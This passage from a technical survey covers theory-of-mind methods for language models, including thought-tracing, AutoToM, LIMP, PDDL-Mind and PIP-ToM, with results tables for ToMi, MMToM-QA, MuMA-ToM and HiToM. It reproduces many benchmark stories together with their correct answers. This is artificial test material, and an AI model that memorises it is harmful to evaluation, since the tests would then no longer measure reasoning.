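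Without the old weight, the numbers from one step carry over to the next only if the program redraws the hypotheses. Earlier evidence can still have an effect because the model rereads the story so far whenever it extends or grades a hypothesis, but the size of that effect then depends on the model.

Without the last two terms, the same action can count twice. Suppose an agent wants milk with probability 0.2 and a book with probability 0.8, and opens the fridge with probability 0.8 if it wants milk and 0.2 if it wants a book. After it opens the fridge, the two goals are equally likely by Bayes' rule. If the model's prompt includes this action and it generates hypotheses in exactly these proportions, half will be about milk and half about the book. Weighting them by 0.8 and 0.2 then gives milk 80 per cent. The full formula also multiplies by each goal's probability before the action, 0.2 or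 0.8, and divides by Q, which is 0.5 for both. Each goal then scores 0.32, so milk gets the correct 50 per cent.

In practice, the weights may more often differ too little to separate the hypotheses. The model writes each hypothesis after reading about the action, so it will tend to write ones that explain the action, and it may then rate the action as likely under all four.

### Results on stories and household searches

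Kim and colleagues tested four ordinary models on 600 questions from ParaphrasedToMi, the reworded version of ToMi, and on 200 text-only questions from MMToM-QA. In the household questions they replaced the names of rooms and objects with letters, because the simulator sometimes puts things in odd places, such as a remote control in a fridge. That also prevents a model from using what it knows about kitchens. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent for the model alone, then with thought-tracing, then with thought-tracing and chain-of-thought prompting:

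| Model | ToMi, false belief | ToMi, true belief | Household, belief | Household, goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5, 84.5, 83.0 | 80.5, 67.5, 65.5 | 74.5, 78.4, 93.1 | 39.8, 37.8, 42.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5, 62.0, 87.5 | 70.0, 80.5, 66.5 | 50.0, 59.8, 79.4 | 42.9, 27.6, 35.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.5, 83.0, 73.5 | 66.0, 65.5, 49.5 | 70.6, 75.5, 80.4 | 28.6, 21.4, 46.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 39.0, 63.0, 80.0 | 75.5, 85.5, 72.0 | 51.0, 60.8, 63.7 | 32.7, 29.6, 40.8 |

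Across all ParaphrasedToMi questions, thought-tracing raised GPT-4o's score from 59.5 to 76.0 per cent, compared with 67.0 for chain-of-thought prompting alone. On the household questions, it raised the score from 56.5 to 60.0 per cent, and to 69.0 when the model also reasoned step by step.

The 69.0 is hard to interpret because the published scores for GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompting alone are inconsistent. They are 82.3 for beliefs and 56.1 for goals, which average about 69, but the published overall score is 56.0. If the overall score is right, thought-tracing added 13 points. If the two separate scores are right, it added nothing overall and made the answers about goals worse.

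Thought-tracing by itself lowered all four models' accuracy on questions about goals. Llama's fell by 15 points, which lowered its household average from 47.0 to 44.0. Kim and colleagues read through the errors and found the same mistake that GPT-4 had made on the original test. When a person kept coming across an object and leaving it, the models wrote hypotheses that the person wanted that object.

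Low grades for every hypothesis are a sign that the right one is missing, but the program loses this information when it rescales the grades. Suppose all four hypotheses are that David wants chips. Someone who wants chips is unlikely to close a cabinet on them, so the action should be graded "very unlikely" under all four. After rescaling, each hypothesis still has a weight of 0.25.

Kim and colleagues wondered whether the notes on perception caused the mistake, since the object the person has seen keeps appearing in them. But removing the notes did not raise the average score on the household test for any of the three models they tried. The mistake also doesn't seem to come from losing track of events. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, report that GPT-4o had a correct record of a search in which Karen saw chips in a microwave and left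 them there, yet still concluded that she was looking for chips. They also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning step by step, scored 93.3 per cent on the household test's belief questions and 51.5 per cent on its goal questions.

### Which part does the work

To see what each part contributed, Kim and colleagues removed the notes on perception from three models' traces, and separately gave all the hypotheses equal weights. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points:

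| Model | ToMi, no perception | ToMi, equal weights | Household, no perception | Household, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −16.2 | −4.2 | −7.0 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −12.8 | −1.8 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −19.5 | −4.3 | −2.0 | −9.0 |

Thought-tracing had raised these models' ToMi scores by 16.5, 14.0 and 19.5 points, and removing the notes erased almost all of that gain. On such stories the method seems to help mainly in the same way as PercepToM, by making the model work out who perceived what before it answers. The weights matter less, as expected if most hypotheses already fit the action. They matter relatively more in the household searches, where the person's actions are the main evidence, but a four-point difference on 200 questions is only eight answers.

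GPT-4o shows a similar pattern on FANToM, which tests models on conversations that people leave and rejoin. Thought-tracing raised the share of conversations in which GPT-4o answered every question correctly from 11.1 to 41.5 per cent. Chain-of-thought prompting alone raised it to 40.7 per cent, and the two methods together raised it to 54.7 per cent. Using equal weights did not change GPT-4o's score, but removing perception lowered it by 17 points.

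BigToM could have been a better test of the weights, because its backward questions ask for a belief given an action, but Kim and colleagues probably filtered out many of those questions. They had 510 people re-answer a sample of 600 items and kept only the 249 on which more than 90 per cent agreed. Agreement on the backward questions averaged 79 per cent for false beliefs and 68 per cent for true ones. GPT-4o already scored 98.0 per cent on the remaining items without help.

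The method is also slow. If the model extends and grades each hypothesis in a separate call, every action takes at least eight calls. For this reason, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) left thought-tracing out of their *MindZero* experiments on helping someone while they work.

### Seeing ignorance where there is none

Kim and colleagues also tested reasoning models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. These are their scores on ParaphrasedToMi in per cent, with OpenAI's low, medium and high effort settings in that order:

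| Model | False belief | True belief |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 100 | 36.0 |
| o1 | 98.5, 96.0, 97.0 | 37.0, 45.5, 49.0 |
| o3-mini | 62.5, 90.5, 99.5 | 65.5, 38.5, 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 |
| QwQ 32B preview | 27.5 | 90.0 |

The second column suggests that o1-preview attributed false beliefs to most characters, including those who knew where the object was. Its strong result in the first column therefore may not mean that it had mastered false belief.

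Chain-of-thought prompting raised the false-belief scores of all four ordinary models but lowered their true-belief scores, with GPT-4o's falling from 80.5 to 58.0. Thought-tracing without chain-of-thought prompting also raised every false-belief score, but only GPT-4o lost much accuracy on true beliefs.

Kim and colleagues state that true-belief accuracy falls as reasoning effort rises. This was true of o3-mini, but de Haan and colleagues point out that o1 improved with effort. Accuracy did not generally rise with longer reasoning. On the household questions, more effort raised o3-mini's score from 55.0 to 71.5 per cent, while o1 stayed at about 76 per cent. On ParaphrasedToMi, the reasoning models wrote more before wrong answers about beliefs than before right ones. DeepSeek-R1 went through an average of 9.7 lines of thought when it was wrong and 6.2 when it was right. On the household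 questions, the number was about the same for right and wrong answers.

A later paper, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, found a stronger effect on questions about beliefs about beliefs. o3 scored 83.8 per cent on HiToM at its lowest effort setting and 69.3 at its highest. Stopping the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens raised its score from 48.1 to 70.6. Changing the effort setting made hardly any difference on the two other tests.

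### Do later models have the same bias?

The bias predates reasoning models. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a 2023 test in which Sam finds a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 gave a 95 per cent probability to the answer that she believes the bag is full of chocolate, although she can see the popcorn.

The most careful check on newer models is *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026). The researchers took 12 stories in which someone moves an object and made 16 versions of each. The versions differ in whether the main character sees the move, in the order in which the text mentions the locations, and in whether the last sentence begins by saying where the character "thinks" the object is or where the character "goes to get" it. The researchers compared the probabilities that 17 open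 models gave to the two locations as the next words.

Larger models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. The wording made a large difference, as these results for the OLMo 2 family show, in per cent:

| Size (parameters) | "Thinks", false belief | "Thinks", true belief | "Goes to get", false belief | "Goes to get", true belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 56 | 69 | 4 | 100 |
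| 13 billion | 94 | 19 | 54 | 90 |
| 32 billion | 98 | 35 | 83 | 75 |

Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the models have learned how English speakers use "thinks." Someone who says "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" tends to doubt it, because a speaker who was sure would say "Alex knows." To test this, they calculated the average difference in a model's internal activity between the "thinks" and "knows" wordings. Subtracting this difference from the 7-billion-parameter model's activity as it read true-belief stories made its answers more accurate. Adults also find true-belief stories slightly harder than false-belief ones, but the gap is much smaller than in the models.

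The scores in the table are from models trained only to predict text, so reasoning training cannot have created their bias. In the wider sample, however, reasoning training did lower accuracy on true beliefs. The word "thinks" probably doesn't explain all of o1's errors, because ToMi's first-order questions ask where someone will look. The method also scores the next words directly, whereas o1 writes out its reasoning first.

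The evidence for this bias is weaker for the strongest reasoning models. GPT-5's near-perfect result in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* was on false beliefs, and a model that always chose the old location would do as well. Every model failed the story from de Haan and colleagues in which Adu comes home to a flower in plain view, and that failure looks more like the bias. But the story also states that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and a reader could take the question to be about where he looks first.

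Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite imbalance on a different task in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026). Models had to act so that someone else would come to hold a particular belief, and Claude's odds of success were about a sixth as high when that belief was false as when it was true. Planning to mislead someone differs from judging what they know, so this result is little evidence of whether Claude would attribute a true belief to a character. Testing that directly would require giving the newest models matched stories like those of Kouwenhoven and colleagues and letting them reason before they reply.

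## Letting the model choose which mental states to include (AutoToM)

Someone has to decide which mental states an inverse-planning system will consider before it can compare hypotheses. BIP-ALM, by Jin and colleagues, considers only which object a person wants and where that person thinks it might be, which is enough for household searches. But its formula has no term for what one person thinks another wants, and on a test about two people who help, hinder and talk to each other, it scored 33.9 per cent, when guessing would score 33.3.

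For each question, AutoToM (Zhang et al., NeurIPS 2025) uses a language model to choose which mental states to include.

### Two people who help, hinder and talk (MuMA-ToM)

*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) is the test with two people. It has 900 questions, each with three possible answers, about 225 scenes generated in a household simulator. In each scene, one person is helping the other, hindering the other or acting independently. A video shows part of what happens, and text, which may be a conversation, supplies the rest.

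In one scene, John asks Mary where the beer is. She tells him it is on the coffee table, and he finds it there. The obvious explanation is that she knew where it was and wanted to help. But she may have wanted to send him to the wrong place, mistakenly thought the beer was somewhere else, and helped by accident. What she said depends on three unknowns: what she believes about the beer, whether she wants to help, and what she thinks John wants. Several combinations explain it equally well, so each question supplies or implies enough about two of the unknowns to settle the third:

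| Question about | Scene | Assumption | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a belief | Mary tells John the beer is on the coffee table, and he finds it there | Mary is trying to hinder John | The coffee table is where she is least likely to think the beer is |
| a social goal | Jessica sends Kevin to a cabinet for a magazine, and there is none inside | Jessica knows what is in the cabinet | She is trying to hinder him |
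| a belief about a goal | David puts a book on a desk, and Sarah moves it to a coffee table | Each option includes a motive for Sarah | She thought he wanted it on the coffee table and was helping |

These assumptions make one answer clearly the best, but they can also let a careful reader find it without seeing the scene. In Sarah's case, one wrong option is that she was trying to help David by moving the book away from where she thought he wanted it. The other is that she was trying to hinder him by moving it to where she thought he wanted it. Neither makes sense, so the reader could rule out both. GPT-4o still answered only 48 per cent of the questions about beliefs about goals correctly when Zhang and colleagues tested it. The survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* also notes that MuMA-ToM covers only two people and three social goals.

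### Inverse planning in ordinary sentences (LIMP)

Shi and colleagues also built LIMP (Language model-based Inverse Multi-agent Planning), a system for this test. It combines the video and text into one written account. It then turns each possible answer into a hypothesis that gives a value to each of the three unknowns, for example that Mary wants to hinder John, thinks he wants the beer and thinks it is in the fridge. Finally, a language model estimates how likely the person's actions and remarks would be under each hypothesis. To represent what Mary thinks John wants, LIMP includes his goal in the "state" that she has beliefs about.

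LIMP uses ordinary sentences instead of BIP-ALM's symbolic facts, so it can work with a general-purpose language model without fine-tuning. It scored 76.6 per cent on MuMA-ToM, 13 points more than GPT-4o alone.

But LIMP always works with the same three unknowns and assumes goals and beliefs are about finding an object in a home. When Zhang and colleagues ran it on other tests, it scored 44.6 per cent on ToMi and 6.5 per cent on HiToM, the test of higher-order beliefs. Saxena and colleagues point out that HiToM questions have 15 options, so guessing would score about 6.7 per cent. Replacing the symbols with sentences evidently wasn't enough to make the method general.

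### How AutoToM answers a question

AutoToM builds an agent model, which is a set of variables, such as belief and goal, and the links between them that lead to an action. It goes through these steps:

1. **Extract the events.** A language model works out whose mind the question is about. It lists that person's actions and remarks in order, each as one time step, and the state of the world at each step.
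2. **Propose a small agent model.** The language model picks the variables that the question seems to need from a list of five: state, observation, belief, action and goal. At first it considers only the last time step.
3. **Sample values.** For each hidden variable, the language model suggests a few possible values, such as "she sees that the roses are damaged". The program discards those that are very unlikely, such as seeing something in another room.
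4. **Estimate the probabilities.** The language model estimates each factor separately, such as the probability of an observation given the state, or of an action given a belief and a goal.
5. **Add up.** For every combination of values, the program multiplies the factors. It then adds together all the combinations that give the same answer to the question, which removes the variables that the question didn't ask about.
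6. **Check the result.** If the answer is too uncertain, the program enlarges the agent model and calculates again.

To estimate a factor, the language model reads a statement and replies with A for "likely" or B for "unlikely". AutoToM can presumably use the probability of A as its estimate, since GPT-4o's interface provides that probability.

However, an action can count as "likely" without having a high probability. One of the action prompts includes the instruction to choose "likely" for anything possible, even if it isn't certain. Several different actions could therefore all score close to 1 under the same goal, as they can in thought-tracing.

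### When to add a mental state

AutoToM decides whether an agent model is good enough by calculating its utility:

utility = −H − 0.02 × number of hidden variables

H is the entropy of the answer, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each possible answer. It measures uncertainty and is 0 when one answer is certain. With two possible answers, it is highest, at 0.693, when they are equally likely. AutoToM accepts the answer if the utility is above −0.693. Otherwise, it tries each variable it has left out and keeps the one that increases the utility most. The penalty of 0.02 prevents it from adding variables that barely reduce the uncertainty.

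Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a story from BigToM about a florist named Kavya, who wants to make a beautiful bouquet. She sees fresh roses in her shop. Without her knowing, a monkey sneaks in and nibbles the petals. She then starts arranging the roses. The question is whether she thinks they are fresh or damaged.

| | First agent model | Enlarged agent model |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | state, observation, belief | state, observation, belief, action, goal |
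| Hidden variables | 2 | 3 |
| Probability that she thinks the roses are fresh | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Entropy | 0.693 | 0.135 |
| Cost | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Utility | −0.733 | −0.195 |

The first agent model leaves out Kavya's action, so AutoToM can't infer whether she has noticed the damage. The utility is below the threshold, so AutoToM adds her action and her goal. The action adds no penalty because it isn't hidden. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to use roses she thinks are damaged, so the probability that Kavya thinks they are fresh rises to 0.97. Starting from even odds, this implies a likelihood ratio of about 32.

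The even odds are surprising, because "unbeknownst to her" already suggests that Kavya doesn't know about the damage. AutoToM seems to have dropped this clue when it converted the story into variables, but her action made up for the loss.

If adding variables doesn't help enough, AutoToM goes back one time step and tries again. In one MMToM-QA question, Mark has searched the stove and four kitchen cabinets for a salmon and is about to open the microwave. His search takes 23 time steps, but AutoToM uses only the last one. It gives a probability of 0.998 to the answer that he thinks there is a salmon in the microwave. BIP-ALM gave about 0.65 to the corresponding answer about Elizabeth and her water glass.

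### Beliefs about beliefs (HiToM)

To work out where Anne thinks Sally believes the milk is, AutoToM picks one state of the world that Anne might believe in. It treats this state as real and infers Sally's belief from it. It can repeat these steps for any order of belief. Using a single state keeps the calculation small but discards Anne's uncertainty. If she thinks the milk is on the table with probability 0.6 and in the fridge with probability 0.4, AutoToM uses only one of these possibilities to infer Sally's belief.

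*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests this kind of reasoning with generated stories about five characters who move an object between containers and leave the room one by one. Each story has five questions, ranging from where the object really is to a fourth-order belief about its location. Half of the stories also include lies.

In one story, five people are in a workshop with a pear. Emma puts it in a blue suitcase and leaves, followed by Charlotte and then Benjamin. Aiden moves the pear to a blue crate and leaves. Isabella moves it to a red treasure chest and leaves last. Outside, Aiden tells everyone that the pear is in a blue drawer.

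The answers depend on assumptions given with the story. Listeners believe a speaker who left the room after they did, because that person may know more, and speakers think all their listeners believe them. Charlotte therefore thinks the pear is in the drawer. Isabella left after Aiden, so she still thinks it is in the chest, but Aiden thinks she believes it is in the drawer. A model has to apply these assumptions as well as keep track of who saw what, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean it lost track of a belief.

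In June 2023, GPT-4 answered slightly under 60 per cent of the questions correctly. He et al. also used a stricter score, which gives credit for an answer only if the model also answered all the lower-order questions about the same story correctly. On this score, the models fell from nearly perfect on questions about the object's real location to nearly zero on questions about fourth-order beliefs. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) reports much better results on another test, where GPT-4 performed about as well as people on questions from second to sixth order.

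### Results on five tests

Zhang and colleagues compared AutoToM with other methods on five tests. All of the methods in the table used GPT-4o except the two reasoning models, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The scores are in per cent:

| Method | ToMi | BigToM | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | HiToM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.0 | 82.4 | 44.0 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 63.4 |
| SimToM | 79.9 | 77.5 | 51.0 | 47.6 | 71.0 | 65.4 |
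| BIP-ALM | 55.6 | 50.3 | 56.2 | 33.9 | 14.5 | 42.1 |
| LIMP | 44.6 | 61.7 | 55.3 | 76.6 | 6.5 | 48.9 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 73.1 | 86.9 | 64.7 | 70.0 | 75.0 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 78.0 | 82.8 | 54.0 | 82.6 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| AutoToM | 88.3 | 86.9 | 83.0 | 81.4 | 72.5 | 82.4 |

These figures are from the paper's June 2025 revision. In an early version, AutoToM scored 75.5 per cent on MMToM-QA. For HiToM, the researchers used only the 200 questions about the shortest stories.

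AutoToM raised GPT-4o's score on every test. The gain on BigToM was small overall and came entirely from false-belief questions and backward questions, in which the observer has to infer a belief from an action. On the backward questions, GPT-4o alone scored 63.5 per cent for true beliefs and 62.0 for false ones, and AutoToM raised these scores to 73.0 and 78.5. SimToM scored 25.0 and 75.0, about what one would expect if it usually answered that the character hadn't noticed the change, regardless of what she did next.

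AutoToM averages eight points higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, but most of this lead comes from MMToM-QA. On the other four tests, its average lead is three points, and Gemini does slightly better on MuMA-ToM and HiToM. AutoToM answers three more HiToM questions correctly than SimToM does.

On MMToM-QA, AutoToM scored 96.7 per cent on beliefs and 69.3 per cent on goals. None of the language models that answered without inverse planning, including the reasoning models, scored above 44.7 per cent on goals, so inverse planning evidently helped in a way that longer reasoning did not. Liao and colleagues later raised GPT-4o's results to 92.56 per cent on MuMA-ToM and 95.00 per cent on the shortest HiToM stories with PIP-ToM, which adjusts the scores used in inverse planning according to what each person could know. Unaided models have also become better at tracking beliefs. Several 2026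 models scored above 60 on another test's strictest measure, compared with 12.3 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 87.5 for people, according to *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*.

Some of AutoToM's prompts include rules that closely fit MuMA-ToM, although Zhang and colleagues describe the method as free of domain-specific knowledge. One rule says that people who want to help are likely to say what they believe, while people who want to hinder are likely to say something different. This rule is almost enough to answer the question about Mary and the beer. Another prompt explains when someone who wants to help or hinder would move an object, and the question about Sarah depends on this. AutoToM therefore chooses the variables automatically but connects them using a policy that people partly wrote.

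### Fixed variables and longer histories

To find out whether choosing the variables and time steps mattered, Zhang and colleagues switched off parts of the method. The last column gives the average number of language-model calls per question:

| Version | ToMi | BigToM | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | HiToM | Average | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoToM | 88.3 | 86.9 | 83.0 | 81.4 | 72.5 | 82.4 | 27 |
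| Always the same full set of variables | 76.0 | 86.5 | 82.7 | 50.8 | 67.0 | 72.6 | 30 |
| No added variables | 85.8 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 66.5 | 77.5 | 24 |
| Last time step only | 68.4 | 77.8 | 76.5 | 78.3 | 44.5 | 69.1 | 16 |
| All time steps | 86.0 | 79.1 | 76.2 | 79.3 | 69.0 | 77.9 | 47 |

The full set consists of the five variables in the partially observable decision process. Using it every time made almost no difference on BigToM and MMToM-QA, where those are usually the right variables. It lowered the score on MuMA-ToM by 31 points, probably because the set has no variable for what one person thinks another wants. It lowered the score on ToMi by 12 points. Characters in ToMi move objects for no particular reason, so an observer who treats each move as a sign of what they want or believe infers too much from it.

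Using only the last time step lowered scores most on HiToM and ToMi, where the answer depends on what a character saw earlier. Using every time step also lowered all five scores, which is surprising because an observer with exact probabilities would not, on average, become less accurate by considering more evidence. On MMToM-QA, accuracy fell by seven points while calls per question rose from 18 to 101. Accuracy probably fell because each estimated probability contains some error, and the errors build up as the program multiplies more of them. If so, AutoToM succeeds partly because it stops early.

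Even with early stopping, AutoToM uses about 10,000 tokens per question. Partly to reduce this kind of token use, researchers have since trained models to make such inferences in a single pass.

### Comparing its confidence with people's

AutoToM gives a probability for each answer, so Zhang and colleagues could compare its confidence with people's. They wrote text descriptions of six maze scenarios from the 2009 study by Baker and colleagues and seven food-truck scenarios from the 2017 one. The table shows how closely each method's ratings correlated with those of the original participants:

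| Judgement | AutoToM | GPT-4o | o3-mini, high effort | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals in the maze | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Desires, food trucks | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Beliefs, food trucks | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.60 |

The reasoning models matched people slightly better than AutoToM did in the maze, where the agent can see everything. AutoToM matched them better with the food trucks, where the student can't see the far parking spot and the observer has to infer desires and beliefs together. Its correlations there are close to the 0.91 and 0.78 that Baker and colleagues got with a planner, although seven scenarios are too few for a precise comparison.

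Confidence is also useful to a helper that has to act before it is sure. In a simulated home, a helper watched someone do chores such as setting the table, guessed the goal and joined in. AutoToM kept up to 20 possible goals and multiplied each goal's weight by the likelihood of each new action, so earlier evidence carried over, which thought-tracing doesn't guarantee. A helper that used AutoToM sped up the work by 27.7 per cent on average over 20 tasks. The figure was 6.8 per cent when GPT-4o guessed the goals directly and 6.3 per cent when the helper chose goals at random. The researchers did not try reasoning models, which took more than a minute per step.

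### Confident but wrong

The utility rises with certainty, whether or not the answer is right. If AutoToM had assigned a probability of 0.97 to Kavya thinking the roses were damaged, the utility would still have been −0.195. The threshold is also easy to pass. With two possible answers and three hidden variables, AutoToM stops as soon as one answer reaches a probability of about 0.67. With three possible answers, it stops at about 0.80 if the other two are equally likely.

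Stopping early is risky when earlier actions support a different goal. In the earlier example, an agent who wants either milk or a book opens a fridge with milk in plain view and closes it without taking any. Closing the fridge, taken alone, gives the book a probability of 0.86. With three hidden variables, the utility is −0.47, so AutoToM would accept "a book" without taking into account that the agent opened the fridge. Opening it was equally strong evidence for milk, so the two actions cancel out.

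Small differences between estimates can also look like strong evidence. The language model scores each hypothesis in a separate prompt, so its scores for similar hypotheses may be inconsistent. Suppose it gives the action a likelihood of 0.01 under one hypothesis and 0.001 under another. The difference could come from the wording of the prompts, but rescaling turns these scores into probabilities of 0.91 and 0.09. AutoToM would accept the first hypothesis, even though the low scores suggest that the right one is missing.

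A missing detail can have the same effect. In another BigToM story, a chef named Kofi adds peanut butter to a groundnut soup. An apprentice mistakenly replaces it with tomato paste, and Kofi goes on cooking. AutoToM's answer was that Kofi thought the soup contained tomato paste. It had assumed that he saw the tomato paste, although the story doesn't say so. It had also recorded his goal as making a traditional groundnut soup, without specifying that he wanted peanut butter in it, so it seemed plausible that he would go on cooking even if he believed the soup contained tomato paste.

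Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AutoToM sometimes leaves out a relevant mental state. In Kofi's case, it included the right kinds of mental state but gave them the wrong values, so adding more variables would not have corrected the mistake. The mistake was easy to find because AutoToM displays the values it used. After a user pointed out the unsupported observation and the incomplete goal, AutoToM recalculated and gave the right answer.

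## Recording who saw what outside the language model (PDDL-Mind and PIP-ToM)

AutoToM answered the question about Kofi's soup incorrectly because it assumed he had seen the tomato paste. A language model made that assumption while working on that one question, and nothing checked it. PDDL-Mind and PIP-ToM, both from 2026, keep a separate record of what happened and who saw or heard it. A language model helps to write the record, but a program maintains it, so the model doesn't have to rebuild it from the story for every question.

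A model could instead keep the record in its own written reasoning. Qian and colleagues tested this with their ledger prompt. It raised Qwen3-32B's score on BigToM from 88.5 to 96.5 per cent but lowered it from 53.4 to 24.8 on HiToM, which has longer stories and nested beliefs. GPT-5.4 averaged 72.6 per cent over five tests when it answered directly, 77.7 with the ledger and 95.6 with UserHarness, which keeps the record as symbols outside the model's prose. For the much smaller Qwen3-14B, the averages were 45.9, 49.8 and 95.0.

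### Discrete world models and EnigmaToM

SymbolicToM's graphs were an early record of this kind, but their update rules suited only one test. In two later methods, language models wrote more of the record.

In *A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models*, Huang, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) split a story into up to five chunks. After each chunk, the model briefly describes the scene and what each person believes. It then reads these descriptions along with the story when it answers. In one ToMi story, Isabella moves some pyjamas from a bottle to a drawer, and then Benjamin leaves. GPT-4 wrote that Benjamin had left before the move when it used chain-of-thought prompting, but it got the order right with the descriptions.

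The method's best score on FANToM was 57.9 per cent, compared with 40.3 for chain-of-thought prompting, but the two were about equal on ToMi. The number of chunks affected the accuracy of the model's descriptions, which fell when Huang and colleagues left the chunk boundaries to the model and it split the text after every sentence.

*EnigmaToM* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives more of the task to a program. A language model supplies the state of each important person and object after every event. The program uses the characters' locations to build one graph of where everything happened and one graph per character that hides the events the character missed. For a question about what Anne thinks Sally believes, it hides the events that either of them missed. It therefore needs only six graphs for five characters, whatever the order of belief, whereas the number of graphs in SymbolicToM grows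 exponentially.

On HiToM, EnigmaToM raised GPT-4o's score from 52.1 to 73.3 per cent. The gain came from the masks, since the score fell to 44.2 without them. Removing the added facts about people and objects raised the score slightly, to 75.1, perhaps partly because some of the facts were wrong. Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model to supply these facts, and when they checked its output on ToMi by hand, about a fifth of the facts did not follow from the story.

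### Checking every action (PDDL-Mind)

Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PDDL-MIND*, don't rely on a language model to work out how the scene changes. They wrote the rules in advance in PDDL, the planning notation that NIPE also uses, although PDDL-Mind has no planner. The rules cover seven actions, such as moving, opening a container and telling someone something. They also define the facts that the program can record, including "seen" and "heard". PDDL-Mind then works in four steps:

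1. The language model translates the description of the scene into starting facts.
2. It translates the story into a list of actions.
3. A program checks each action against the current facts. Opening a container, for example, requires the person and the container to be in the same place. If the condition holds, the program marks the container as open and everything inside as seen by that person. Otherwise, it ignores the action.
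4. The language model reads the remaining actions, with what the person had seen and heard after each one, and reasons step by step to an answer.

In one household search, Karen opens and closes the fridge and then the microwave. The language model's list begins with a move from the kitchen to the fridge, but the checked list leaves this step out because the fridge is in the kitchen and she hasn't changed rooms. Opening the fridge adds two bowls and a bottle of wine to the objects she has seen, and opening the microwave adds a salmon, a condiment bottle and some chips. Another salmon is in the stove, but she hasn't opened the stove, so that salmon isn't added. SymbolicToM's rule for updating beliefs would have added it.

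The language model never has to estimate a probability, and each question takes three calls, compared with about 18 for AutoToM on household searches. Yi and colleagues inspected 40 of the checked lists and found 36 fully correct. The table gives accuracy on MMToM-QA in per cent, from the text alone:

| Model and method | Belief | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, chain-of-thought | 85.3 | 43.5 |
| GPT-4o, discrete world models | 46.0 | 28.5 |
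| GPT-4o, PDDL-Mind | 91.0 | 85.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, chain-of-thought | 93.3 | 51.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, discrete world models | 76.6 | 59.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, PDDL-Mind | 92.7 | 89.0 |

PDDL-Mind with GPT-4o averages 88.35 per cent, above AutoToM's 83.0 and the 82.5 that people scored from the text. GPT-4o did much worse with the free-form descriptions of discrete world models than with chain-of-thought prompting, so an unreliable record doesn't help.

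### Are goal errors really tracking errors?

Yi and colleagues conclude that language models reason adequately and fail these tests mainly because they lose track of the state of the world. GPT-4o's goal score supports this, since it nearly doubled when the model received a checked record. But a model that had lost track of what Karen saw should also do badly on questions about her beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 93.3 per cent of those correctly without PDDL-Mind. Adding PDDL-Mind did not improve that score, but it raised Claude's goal score by 37.5 points. GPT-5.4 shows a similar gap without help, scoring 98 per cent on beliefs and about 50 per cent on goals.

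Yi and colleagues also tested a version that gave GPT-4o the translated actions without the record of what the person had seen. GPT-4o scored 77.4 per cent overall with this version, compared with 61.4 per cent with chain-of-thought prompting on the original story. More than half of PDDL-Mind's gain therefore came without any tracked states. The translation may help with goals. Readers of the original text have to notice for themselves that Karen took nothing from the microwave, and many people missed this. It is easier to notice in a bare list in which she opens and closes the microwave, especially as the prompt also names the actions that were possible.

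Of 40 remaining errors that Yi and colleagues examined, 27 came from faulty reasoning about a correct record and 13 from a faulty translation. In Karen's case, GPT-4o had to choose between chips and a remote control. It wrote that she seemed to be looking for something else because she had left the chips, but it then chose the chips because nothing she did pointed to a remote control.

Many goal errors thus look more like failures to use what the person knows than failures to track it. The record may therefore work like the reminder that helped Llama predict what Mary would do in the SimpleToM experiments.

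### A store for each person (PIP-ToM)

PIP-ToM, which Liao and colleagues developed, combines a record with inverse planning by adjusting AutoToM's likelihood scores.

The system keeps a store for each person. An event enters someone's store only if that person saw it, heard it or did it, and the entry includes its source. If Mary tells Michael that the carrot is in the fridge, both stores record that she said so, not that the carrot is there. This matters for judging whether she meant to help, because her own store may show that she knew the carrot wasn't there.

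PIP-ToM also rewrites each candidate answer as a typed claim that specifies the kind of mental state, who holds it, what it concerns and its proposed value. For example, "David thinks the wine glass is in the left cabinet" becomes a belief held by David about the wine glass, with the left cabinet as its value. The type determines which evidence is relevant. A claim about a belief depends mostly on what the person perceived, a claim about a goal also depends on what they did, and a claim about helping or hindering depends on how their words compare with their beliefs.

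Each relevant piece of evidence then produces a factor. Evidence for the claim gives a factor above 1, evidence against it gives one below 1, and missing or unclear evidence gives exactly 1. The program multiplies AutoToM's local score, the estimated likelihood at one point in the calculation, by these factors:

new score = min(1, old score × factor₁ × factor₂ × …)

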